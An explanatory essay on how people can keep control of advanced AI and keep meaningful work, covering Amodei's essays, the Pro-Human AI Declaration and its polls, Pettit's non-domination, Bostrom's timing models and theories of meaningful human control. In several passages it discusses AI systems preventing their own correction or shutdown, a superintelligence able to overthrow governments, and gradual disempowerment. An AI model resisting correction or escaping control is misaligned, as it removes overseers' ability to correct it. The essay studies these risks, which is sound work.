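# Keeping People in Control and in Meaningful Work as AI Advances

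## What is being asked of AI developers

Debates about advanced artificial intelligence tend to treat two separate questions as one. The first is what good the technology will do, such as which diseases it will cure or how much richer it will make people. The second is who will direct it in the meantime, and what people will do once machines can do most of their work. Even a complete answer to one may not answer the other. A health minister might be certain that AI will end malaria and still have no idea who could switch the system off, or how an accountant will earn a living in ten years.

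The benefits argument says AI should be developed because of the good it will produce, such as health, knowledge and wealth. The demand for an explanation is the reply that those who develop advanced AI must also explain how people will keep control at each stage and what roles people will have.

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best people in nearly every field.
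- An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, using software tools.
- Compute is the computing power that goes into training and running AI systems.
- Automation has a machine do a task in place of a person, while augmentation makes the person's own work more productive. Software that translates a contract unaided automates the job; software that prepares a draft for a translator to correct augments it.
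- The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, as opposed to the owners of capital.

As of December 2026, AI agents regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI has also solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Developers still lack reliable ways to make these systems behave as intended.

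### The case from benefits

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, gives a detailed version of the benefits argument. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI. The essay covers the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

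Amodei thinks that even this much intelligence would be slowed by experiments on living cells, which can't be hurried, by laws and habits that change slowly, and sometimes by scarce data. He therefore asks, field by field, how much extra intelligence would help, and thinks it would help a great deal in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits progress, and that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. From this he argues that AI could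 help defeat most diseases and, less confidently, that it could help billions of people escape poverty.

Amodei is much less sure about politics. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy and peace in the way it favours health, since better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. He wants democracies to get ahead in AI and use their lead to spread their form of government. So even in a deliberately hopeful essay, who directs AI depends on political effort rather than on the technology itself.

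The last part of the essay, on work and meaning, is short, which Amodei attributes to "a lack of clear answers". He doubts that a task loses its meaning because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and seem not to mind. He finds the economic problem harder. He argues that comparative advantage will keep people employed for a while, because even if AI is better at everything, people and AI both gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage no longer protects jobs, and the present economic system will then stop making sense.

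As a way to provide people with income, Amodei mentions a large universal basic income, which he suspects would be only a small part of a solution. He also imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on what the systems judge worth rewarding, with those judgements ultimately derived from human values. This would solve the income problem, but people would give up a good deal of control, and the essay leaves open who would choose such a system or who could reverse it.

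One argument for leaving this open comes from Amodei, who notes that hunter-gatherers could not have guessed how a mechanised society would feed everyone or what people would do in it. He adds that societies tend to settle such matters gradually, without a central plan. The argument is weaker if AI removes people's bargaining power before they have settled anything, a risk he had come to worry about by 2026.

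### What changed in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 26, 2026), Amodei turned from AI's benefits to its risks. Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

Amodei now doubts that people displaced by AI will move into new kinds of work, as they did when machines took over farming. Farm workers could move to factories and later to offices because the machines had replaced only a narrow range of human abilities. He argues that AI covers most of that range, so it will also be good at whatever new jobs appear. He is also less confident that comparative advantage will protect workers. If AI systems are thousands of times more productive than people, even small transaction costs could make it not worthwhile to trade with people, and wages could be very low where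 trade continued. He repeats a forecast from 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

The 2024 essay treated government and work in separate chapters. In 2026 Amodei connects them, arguing that democracy depends on the economy's need for the whole population, and that ordinary citizens may lose their hold on government if that need disappears. This is a large concession to the demand for an explanation because, if he is right, developers who haven't said what people will do also haven't said how people will stay in charge.

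Amodei's remedies begin with better data on job losses as they happen. He says AI companies can steer their customers towards doing more with the same staff, and employers can reassign people, perhaps even paying them long after their work has stopped producing value in the usual sense. He thinks rich people should give away much more; Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. He also says governments will have to tax progressively, possibly with a tax aimed at AI companies. He describes all of these as ways to "buy time", and hopes AI will by then help redesign markets so that they work for everyone. That hope assumes people will still be directing the AI. He calls stopping or substantially slowing development untenable, since other companies or authoritarian states would carry on, though he would accept slowing slightly if democracies first deny autocracies AI chips.

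Mustafa Suleyman wrote *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) as head of Microsoft AI. In it, he says he has met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert who has a reassuring answer to how we can guarantee that superintelligence is safe. He proposes building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, and limiting their autonomy. He also wants AI to support and grow human roles, but he does not explain what would make that happen when replacing people is cheaper.

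### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Several hundred organisations have signed a public form of the demand, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered about 90 people in New Orleans in January 2026 to agree on it. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union representatives and left-wing organisers. The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, had noticed that corporate interests come to dominate such meetings through their size and money. Excluding the industry must also have made agreement easier, as 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position.

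The coalition published the text, which has 33 principles in five groups, on March 4 (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). Its preamble contrasts two paths. On one, companies race to replace people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decision-making roles. On the other, AI tools that people can trust and control amplify what people can do. The signatories also promise "unprecedented health and prosperity" on the second path, so they accept much of the argument about AI's benefits but disagree about how to achieve them.

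These are the principles that bear most directly on control and on people's roles:

- People should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, and should have both the authority and the capacity to understand, guide, forbid and override it.
- Powerful systems must have an off-switch that lets human operators shut them down promptly.
- Decisions about AI's part in transforming work, society and civic life need democratic support. Neither a company nor a government may impose them alone.
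- AI development must not cause lock-in, meaning that it must not severely narrow humanity's future options or take away people's power over their future for good.
- Developers should design AI to empower its users and avoid enfeebling them, that is, leaving them less able to manage for themselves.

The first of these principles is demanding because it requires "capacity", and real control takes much more than formal authority. An official may have the right to overrule a system but no way to tell when to do so. Another principle comes closest to literally demanding an explanation. If it is not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, the signatories want an independent review before anyone develops it, which puts the burden on the developer. For superintelligence, they want development prohibited until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that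 it can be done safely.

The Declaration's preamble condemns the replacement of people in most jobs, but none of the 33 principles forbids it or describes the work people should have instead. Automating nearly everything would be consistent with the principles on democratic support and shared prosperity if voters backed it and the proceeds were widely shared. The Declaration also doesn't define democratic support, which could mean anything from a referendum to an ordinary act of a legislature. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a body of the main US union federation, endorsed the Declaration with a supplementary statement that focuses on work.

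The signatories are 908 people and 313 organisations. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the economists Daron Acemoğlu and David Autor. Suleyman has also signed, despite the industry's absence from New Orleans. Ekō, a campaigning group, is asking the public to sign through its *Pro Human Declaration* site and aims for one million names. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in March 2026 that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House regard the institute's efforts as doom-mongering that will slow innovation and let China get ahead.

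### What voters chose between

The organisers commissioned their own poll on the principles. It surveyed 1,004 likely US voters through web panels on February 19 and 20, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. About 80% chose keeping humans in charge, 10% chose fast and lightly regulated AI, and 10% were not sure. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 89% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 73% of those who had voted for Trump chose keeping humans in charge.

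In the full questionnaire, Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), voters had to choose between two long statements. Statement A began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and added human control, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and families, privacy rights and company liability. Statement B called for fast progress and freedom to build, with safety coming mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and with markets deciding what works. A parent worried only about chatbots and children had good reason to choose A, so the 80% figure measures support for the whole package.

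A narrower pair of statements in the same poll is better evidence about control. Voters chose between human control, with an off-switch and honest builders, and more independence for AI on the grounds that speed and scale matter. They preferred human control by 77% to 11%, with 12% unsure, so the bundling probably does not explain much of the headline figure. When asked about principles one at a time, 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. Support for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe was lower, at 69%, with 24% not sure. None of the pairs included a specific tradeoff, such as a cancer treatment arriving five years later.

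Quinnipiac University (2026) came closer to doing so in a poll unconnected to the Declaration. It asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if the AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. 81% wanted both, 14% a human alone, and 3% AI alone. In the same poll, 70% expected advances in AI to reduce the number of job opportunities.

### Control, roles and agency

AI developers are being asked for an explanation that covers collective control over AI, economic roles and personal agency. A society could keep one of these and lose another. Collective control is a society's ability to use its institutions to direct, correct or stop AI. Economic roles are jobs and other positions in which people do work that someone else needs. Personal agency is an individual's ability to form their own aims and act on them effectively.

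A democracy could keep collective control of AI while its people choose to give up their economic roles. For example, its parliament could license every large AI system, hold the power to shut any of them down, and vote to automate nearly all jobs and pay every citizen a generous income.

Full employment could exist without collective control. Amodei remarks in a footnote to the 2026 essay that AI systems could pay large numbers of people to act for them in the physical world. Everyone in such an economy might have steady work, such as wiring buildings and moving equipment, while no elected body could change the purpose of that work.

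People could lose their personal agency even if they kept their jobs and their government could still turn the AI off. Amodei worries about people "puppeted" by an AI that watches their every move and tells them what to do and say. Their lives might go well by most measures, but they would have no freedom or pride in what they had done.

A developer who addresses one of these points has therefore not addressed the others. An off-switch does not help a redundant accountant, and a basic income does not settle who decides its size. The three may also depend on one another over time. The parliament in the first example controls its AI on the day of the vote, but a generation later the state might no longer need its citizens' work or taxes, and could start to listen to them less. Researchers call this kind of slow loss of influence, without any sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment.

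## Why benefits alone may not justify the development of AI

The benefits argument would be enough if all that mattered about a technology were how much good it did. People who demand an explanation think it also matters who can change course if the good stops. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. People can enjoy a benefit without having any say over whether it continues.
2. Having a say matters, both in itself and as protection if things go badly.
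3. Some losses of control are permanent.
4. Those who impose the risk of such a loss on others therefore owe them an account of how people will keep control.

In its strong form, the conclusion is that nobody should develop advanced AI without a full plan for every stage. The weak form requires developers to explain the next stage before they enter it. They would have to say what their systems will be able to do, who can stop them, what evidence would make the company turn back, and what will happen to people whose work the systems take over.

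The strong form would probably halt the leading companies today. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", where alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the post.

### Benefits without a say

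Suppose a drug company gives a poor country free insulin. The patients are healthier, but the company can end the shipments next month without asking them.

AI users have already experienced a mild version of this. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. Unlike American customers, customers in Brazil could not vote against the government that did it. The episode is also evidence that a state could still stop a leading company's systems in 2026.

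The premise here is only that people can have benefits without influence. A defender of the benefits argument could reply that the two tend to go together, since healthy, educated and prosperous people are better at standing up for themselves. That may well be true of many past technologies, but even Amodei, in a hopeful 2024 essay, found no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy.

### The kindly master

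The best-known argument that having a say matters in itself comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. He belongs to the republican tradition in political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US party. The Romans contrasted a free person with a slave, who depended on the will of a master, or *dominus*. A slave with a kindly master might do as he pleased almost every day, but only because his master let him. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit explains that for the Romans, being free meant not having a "boss".

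Pettit calls this kind of freedom non-domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination as the power to interfere in another agent's choice more or less at will, whether or not that power is ever used. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving the person about it. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but decides not to. The worker has latitude to speak but not liberty, because the employer still controls the choice.

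The rival view is that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out some awkward consequences. A slave who suffers less interference because he has got better at humouring his master would be freer. A colony that a distant empire mostly ignores would lose freedom by becoming independent if its new government passed more laws than the empire had.

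Non-domination is compatible with one person having power over another. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice, however much she begs. Bob can now frustrate her wishes, but he doesn't dominate her, because he acts on her instructions. An AI system with a great deal of power could in principle be like Bob, but only if people had really set its instructions and could really change them.

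Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people could not be free under a superintelligence. Even if developers built one that cared about human welfare, people would live as they liked only for as long as it let them, like the pets of a kind owner. Sparrow says power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the powerful must justify themselves and people can check them if the justification fails. A friendly superintelligence might listen to everyone and still be impossible to overrule. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider doing AI research at all.

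In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) objects that a perfectly good God would dominate us in exactly the same way, yet many people, including some who don't believe in God, would like there to be one. He also imagines a future in which a decadent humanity decides to protect its life of luxury by attacking any alien civilisation that has superintelligent AI or is close to having it. An AI that could stop these attacks would dominate humanity, but Luck thinks that future is better than one in which the AI could not stop them. He concludes that we should want the best amount of freedom, which may be less than the most we could have, and he compares this to the power parents have over children.

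I think Luck is right that non-domination can't outweigh everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia also treats non-domination as one good among several. But his examples work because he stipulates that the powerful party is good, and he says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

Having a say matters here as protection. Some critics of Pettit hold that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. Even if they are right, people still need a way to get that security. Nobody today could check that an AI system much more capable than its makers will still be kind in thirty years, and if it weren't, the ability to correct it would matter a lot. So a person can reject Pettit's view of freedom and still accept the premise.

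Under Pettit's "eyeball test," people have enough of a say if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He doesn't ask for complete legal protection, because social norms and the fear of being shunned often restrain the powerful well enough. Neither seems likely to restrain a superintelligence. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. People who cannot follow the reasons for a decision will find it hard to contest, even if they have the right to.

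The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real evil is being someone's inferior, and on Pettit's account of his view, only individual human beings can be superior or inferior to one another in this sense. An AI could not then make anyone inferior by itself, though the people who command it could. Pettit's own definition of domination also covers companies, so it applies to a firm that controls the AI everyone relies on, even if the AI does exactly what the firm tells it to.

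### Losses that people cannot reverse

The case for caution is much stronger if a mistake is permanent. A town that decides against damming a valley can build the dam later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. Economists say that waiting has option value, because it is worth something to keep a decision open until you know more.

Many losses of control are temporary, as when Anthropic's models came back after twenty days. The worry is that some systems could make the loss permanent by preventing their own correction or letting a small group prevent it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that, with no slowdown, there will be superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He says, "It would be hard for humanity to recover" (Patel, 2026, *Paul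 Christiano*).

It is less clear that a gradual loss of influence would be permanent. Voters who had become poorer and easier to ignore might still organise and win back some influence. But they would need something to bargain with, and by then the state and the main employers might not need them for much. Waiting still has option value as long as a permanent loss is reasonably likely and people will learn something useful in the meantime.

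### What waiting costs

Waiting also removes options, most obviously for people who die in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about this twice and reached different conclusions because he considered the interests of different groups of people.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that, for a utilitarian who counts all potential lives equally, whether humanity ever settles nearby galaxies matters far more than when. Even on a conservative estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people could realistically delay technology by only years or decades. Bostrom calculates that, for such a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits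 humanity's potential, so a permanent loss of control could count even if everyone survived.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy becomes (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 for any *x* below about 97%. When the launch date can also be chosen, the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety work is slow.

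A simpler calculation helps explain the difference. Suppose building AI now has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss, after which there are no benefits, and waiting five years lowers that chance to 5%. If the loss doesn't happen, the benefits are worth 100 a year. Over 50 years, building now gives an average of 50 × 100 × 0.9 = 4,500, and waiting gives 45 × 100 × 0.95 = 4,275.

| Years counted | Build now | Wait five years |
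|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,500 | 4,275 |
| 95 | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| 500 | 45,000 | 47,025 |

Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about what to do, because one is thinking about the next 50 years and the other about the next 500.

The answer also depends on whether waiting lowers the risk. If five years brought it down only to 9%, the expected benefits of waiting would not catch up with those of going ahead immediately until year 455. If the risk stayed at 10%, they never would. So people who want a delay should also explain how they would use the time. Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety to come just after a very capable system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. His advice, in brief, is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

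The case for building now also depends on whether future people count equally, since nearly everyone who would enjoy the benefits in year 300 is not yet born. If we discount later benefits by more than about 1.1% a year, building now is better over any horizon. Counting only existing people also favors building now. With a 10% risk that halves in five years, Bostrom's simplest model gives each person 1,260 expected years of life from launching now and about 1,178 from waiting five years. Roughly 12% of people now alive would die during the wait, which outweighs the five-point fall in risk. At the same rate of safety progress, a delay would help only if the initial risk were above about 15%.

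I think this is a serious but limited objection to long delays. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. He also accepts that anti-ageing treatments from narrower AI or ordinary medicine could make much longer delays worthwhile. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances, though Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

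More importantly for the argument about control, the risk in Bostrom's model is human extinction. He notes that people might survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals, so on his assumptions the tolerable chance of building one could plausibly be as high as 100%. In the model, a superintelligence that ruled people kindly and cured ageing would count as an enormous gain. Anyone who thinks domination is bad in itself has to account for it separately, for instance by giving life after the superintelligence is launched a lower quality score.

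The table has a similar gap, because it scores a permanent loss at zero, the same as never building AI. Suppose a loss would also take away things people already have, worth another 100 a year. Suppose also that five years of testing would not make the technology safer but would reveal for certain whether it would end in loss. Building now would then give 4,000 over 50 years, while waiting and building only if the tests were good would give 4,050. The extra 50 is small, and real tests are much less reliable, but the gain comes entirely from being able to decide against building after learning more, which is what option value means.

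In Bostrom's most realistic model, safety tests return a pass or a fail, and the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This is close to the weak form of the demand, which requires an explanation of only the next stage. That explanation could take weeks, although a bad one might lead to a longer wait. Delay is a much bigger problem for the strong form, which requires a full plan that might take decades to write or never be finished.

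### Why developers owe an explanation

One could accept everything so far and conclude only that developers should be careful. Why should they also have to explain themselves?

Republican political theorists argue that people need to know the reasons for a decision in order to object to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they want legislatures, courts and agencies to give reasons for their decisions, open those reasons to public debate, and give citizens a forum to challenge them. On this view, a technical agency shouldn't just announce what its experts have decided. If an AI company keeps its plan for retaining control to itself, nobody outside can point out what is wrong with it. Companies are not governments, but republicans also worry about private power, including the power of employers over workers who can't afford to leave.

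Under Sparrow's test, someone outside the company must be able to reject its explanation, so publishing one is only half of what the argument requires. A company that publishes a careful plan but would go ahead regardless of objections has informed people but given them no say in the decision.

The precedents for requiring such a plan are mixed, though a common objection is that no earlier technology had to supply one. The builders of the first power looms did not have to say what weavers would do next, and nobody asked the inventors of the internet to describe the job market of 2026. But drug companies have to pass one stage of trials before starting the next, and nuclear plants need a licence to operate. Their regulators want evidence about the next step, not an account of the whole future of medicine or energy. These precedents tend to support asking AI developers for the same kind of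 evidence, but not for a complete plan. Like power looms, AI could put people out of work, but it might also resist being turned off, which looms could not do.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that people who promised technological solutions in the past had to show how the technology would solve the problem. With AGI, it says, companies promise to transform society without making clear how. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". The institute is criticizing unexplained benefits, but the same habit makes it easy for companies to leave out an explanation of how people would stay in control.

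A better objection is that a plan cannot foresee what people will do. Amodei made this point with his example of hunter-gatherers, who could not have imagined a mechanised economy. A full plan written in 1900 would not have mentioned software engineers, and a full plan for life after superintelligence would probably do no better. I think this objection nearly defeats the strong form, at least if the plan has to describe people's future occupations. It is a much weaker objection to an explanation of the next year or two. An account of control also needn't be a forecast. A constitution, for example, sets out who makes the laws and how voters can remove those lawmakers, without predicting what the laws will be.

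*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo leads, tries to plan more than a decade ahead. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway growth in AI capabilities. They then spend a cautious decade on alignment and on spreading power widely, while "keeping the whole thing reversible", and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, introduces the scenario with the line "Plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". Details of a scenario for 2040 will certainly be wrong, but writing one requires specifying who would have to agree to what.

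Even people who doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon can want a plan for it. On November 27, 2026, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress, discussed how likely it is that, before 2029, AI will improve itself so fast that it becomes more competent than any human expert. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems are likely to treat people. But they agreed that the gap between their estimates isn't huge, and that either estimate makes the situation serious enough to require "a plan that actually makes sense".

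This agreement is useful evidence because Erdil does not share Kokotajlo's alarm. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But their agreement doesn't settle how much the plan must include or whether development should wait for it, since a person with Erdil's views could accept the weak form of the demand and reject the strong one.

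### If rivals build it anyway

If one company stops until it has a good explanation, its competitors may carry on, and the technology will then arrive a little later from a company that cares less. Amodei gave this reason in January for calling a substantial slowdown untenable. The AI Now Institute argues that the belief that someone else will build AGI anyway makes it seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

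In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) supports a global pause but objects to companies stopping on their own with no plan for what happens if the race continues. Without a global deal, he would rather have safety-minded companies in front, so that they can use their lead for alignment research at the last moment, when they have the most capable systems to work with.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that a company could pause conditionally. It would stop research on making its models more capable, move the staff to alignment and products, and start training again if no other company paused. Bostrom also finds a pause by the front-runner relatively attractive, since it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he thinks any lead is currently only a few months.

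Rivals can also change course. Amodei himself asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, and Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within the day, though Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already dissented. Governments were slower to respond. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Donald Trump said on November 20 that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A few days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that AI could threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. It is too early to know whether any of these statements will bind companies or governments.

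The objection works well against the strong form when a single company or country adopts it alone. The weak form requires an explanation, and explaining who can shut down a company's systems usually gives competitors little help. Rivals can even be a reason to demand more before the next stage. Patel reports Christiano's view that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong.

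### Whether everyone needs a role

The demand also covers people's roles, which raises the worry that it imposes one view of the good life. Some people love their jobs, but others would happily give theirs up to look after their children or go fishing, and it isn't obvious why an AI company should have to keep them employed.

Republican political theorists have had a version of this argument. Civic humanists believe that active citizenship is part of living well. Pettit and other civic republicans value it because it helps to protect freedom, and they don't think people must live in any particular way to be free. The case for keeping control of AI can rest on the second view, so it doesn't have to assume that everybody finds politics or work fulfilling.

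The demand for roles is harder to defend on the same grounds. If it means that everyone must have a job, I think the objection succeeds against both the strong and the weak form. Jobs can themselves be a source of domination, as when workers put up with an abusive employer because they need to eat, which is why some republicans favour an unconditional basic income. A more modest demand would be for developers to say what options people will have, including paid work for those who want it, and how people without jobs will be able to defend their income if a government tries to cut it.

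## When human control is real and when it is only nominal

Most proposals for keeping people in charge of AI give somebody the right to approve, correct or stop what a system does. That right can be worth a great deal or almost nothing. Imagine a benefits office where AI agents decide claims and an official may overrule them. If that authority is all she has, her control is nominal. For real control she needs:

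- authority to change a decision, even when her managers would rather she didn't
- enough understanding of the claim and of the agents to recognise a mistake
- time to act before the claimant misses the rent
- a means of intervening that works, such as a command that actually holds a payment
- a workable alternative if she stops the agents, such as colleagues who can still decide claims by hand

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a similar list of conditions for people who review AI decisions, and describes approval without those conditions as largely formal. The list doesn't include an alternative to the AI, but the official may need one just as much. If the office has dismissed its caseworkers, nobody gets paid if she stops the agents, so she will probably leave them running even when she knows something is wrong.

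The public needs the same things on a larger scale. The US government took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. It would find that much harder to do again if hospitals and banks could no longer work without the models.

No one person has to meet every condition, but the people who meet some of them have to be able to communicate with one another. An engineer who understands a flaw can't do much about it if the minister with the power to order a shutdown never hears from her.

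### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of real control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments had agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, since even a person whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

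Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, a system that tracks them would have behaved differently. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A benefits agent could fail in the same way if most of the fraud in its training data came from one postcode. It might look accurate but wrongly flag honest applicants from that postcode.

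Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one designer or user who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must understand both. For example, programmers might know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case nobody meets the condition, even though everyone acted in good faith.

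People sometimes have to exercise their responsibility for an action well before it happens. For example, airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that steer the plane away from danger in a split second. Pilots can override these systems but normally defer to them, so they have a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers have a duty to make that check feasible.

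*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies both conditions to a case in which an Indian ration shop denied someone food under Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system did not track India's constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal.

On this account, people can control a system without operating it. A driverless car that can't cope with cyclists might still be under control if the city gives it a separate lane. Control also doesn't make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war, the weapon tracks the commander's reasons and the crime is easy to trace to the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, and public disputes are often entirely about that question. The benefits agents might track a minister's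 wish to cut spending and ignore everything that matters to claimants.

A further difficulty is that reasons don't always favour one option, as Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. Two job applicants may be good in such different ways that neither is the better choice. A hiring system will still pick one, and we can't use tracking to judge whether it picked correctly. The system could pass such cases to a person, but only if it could recognise them.

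Researchers widely cite tracking and tracing as conditions for meaningful human control, but they have not settled on them. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of work on health care, found tracing in 17 of the records it analysed and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

### Control of the system and control of the outcome

Two recent papers define control very differently. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. The outcome must not already be certain, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling it. Control in this sense need not be control over the AI. A society that could command every AI system might still fail to get what it needs from them, just as a farmer with a good harvest will go hungry if he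 can't cook.

Chin and colleagues think that staying in control takes four things. People must be able to set goals and later change them. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way ("requisite variety"). And the goals of the different parts of an organisation must fit together well enough. AI can damage any of these without gaining control itself. For example, a court loses some control over its verdicts when it receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can examine. Such losses don't require superintelligence, and some have already happened.

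*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control more narrowly, as operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's work. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy. It detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. In the benefits office, a coded limit on how much an agent may deduct from a payment is control, while an appeal or a yearly audit is oversight. An audit may find 500 wrongful refusals and get everyone repaid, but it can't undo an eviction that happened while someone was waiting for the money.

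Oversight can prevent harm only when it leads to control. An alarm is useless if nobody can act on it. But control doesn't always require a person to supervise the system as it runs. Fuel-injector pumps work too fast for that, so engineers set limits in advance, which works because they can specify every relevant situation. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose agent working in changing conditions, so some continuing human judgement is necessary. Manheim and Homewood warn that the person supervising such a system may be there only to meet a formal requirement, because its designers never meant to respect that person's judgement.

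The narrow definition is better for asking whether a safeguard could have stopped a particular mistake, and the broad one for asking whether the public is in charge. Even if the benefits agents never exceed a coded limit, parliament might no longer be able to get the welfare system to do what voters want.

However, the broad definition would count people as being in control even under a kindly master, such as Sparrow's friendly superintelligence. Anyone who shares Pettit's worry about domination would have to add the condition that nobody else can take away people's ability to set and achieve their goals.

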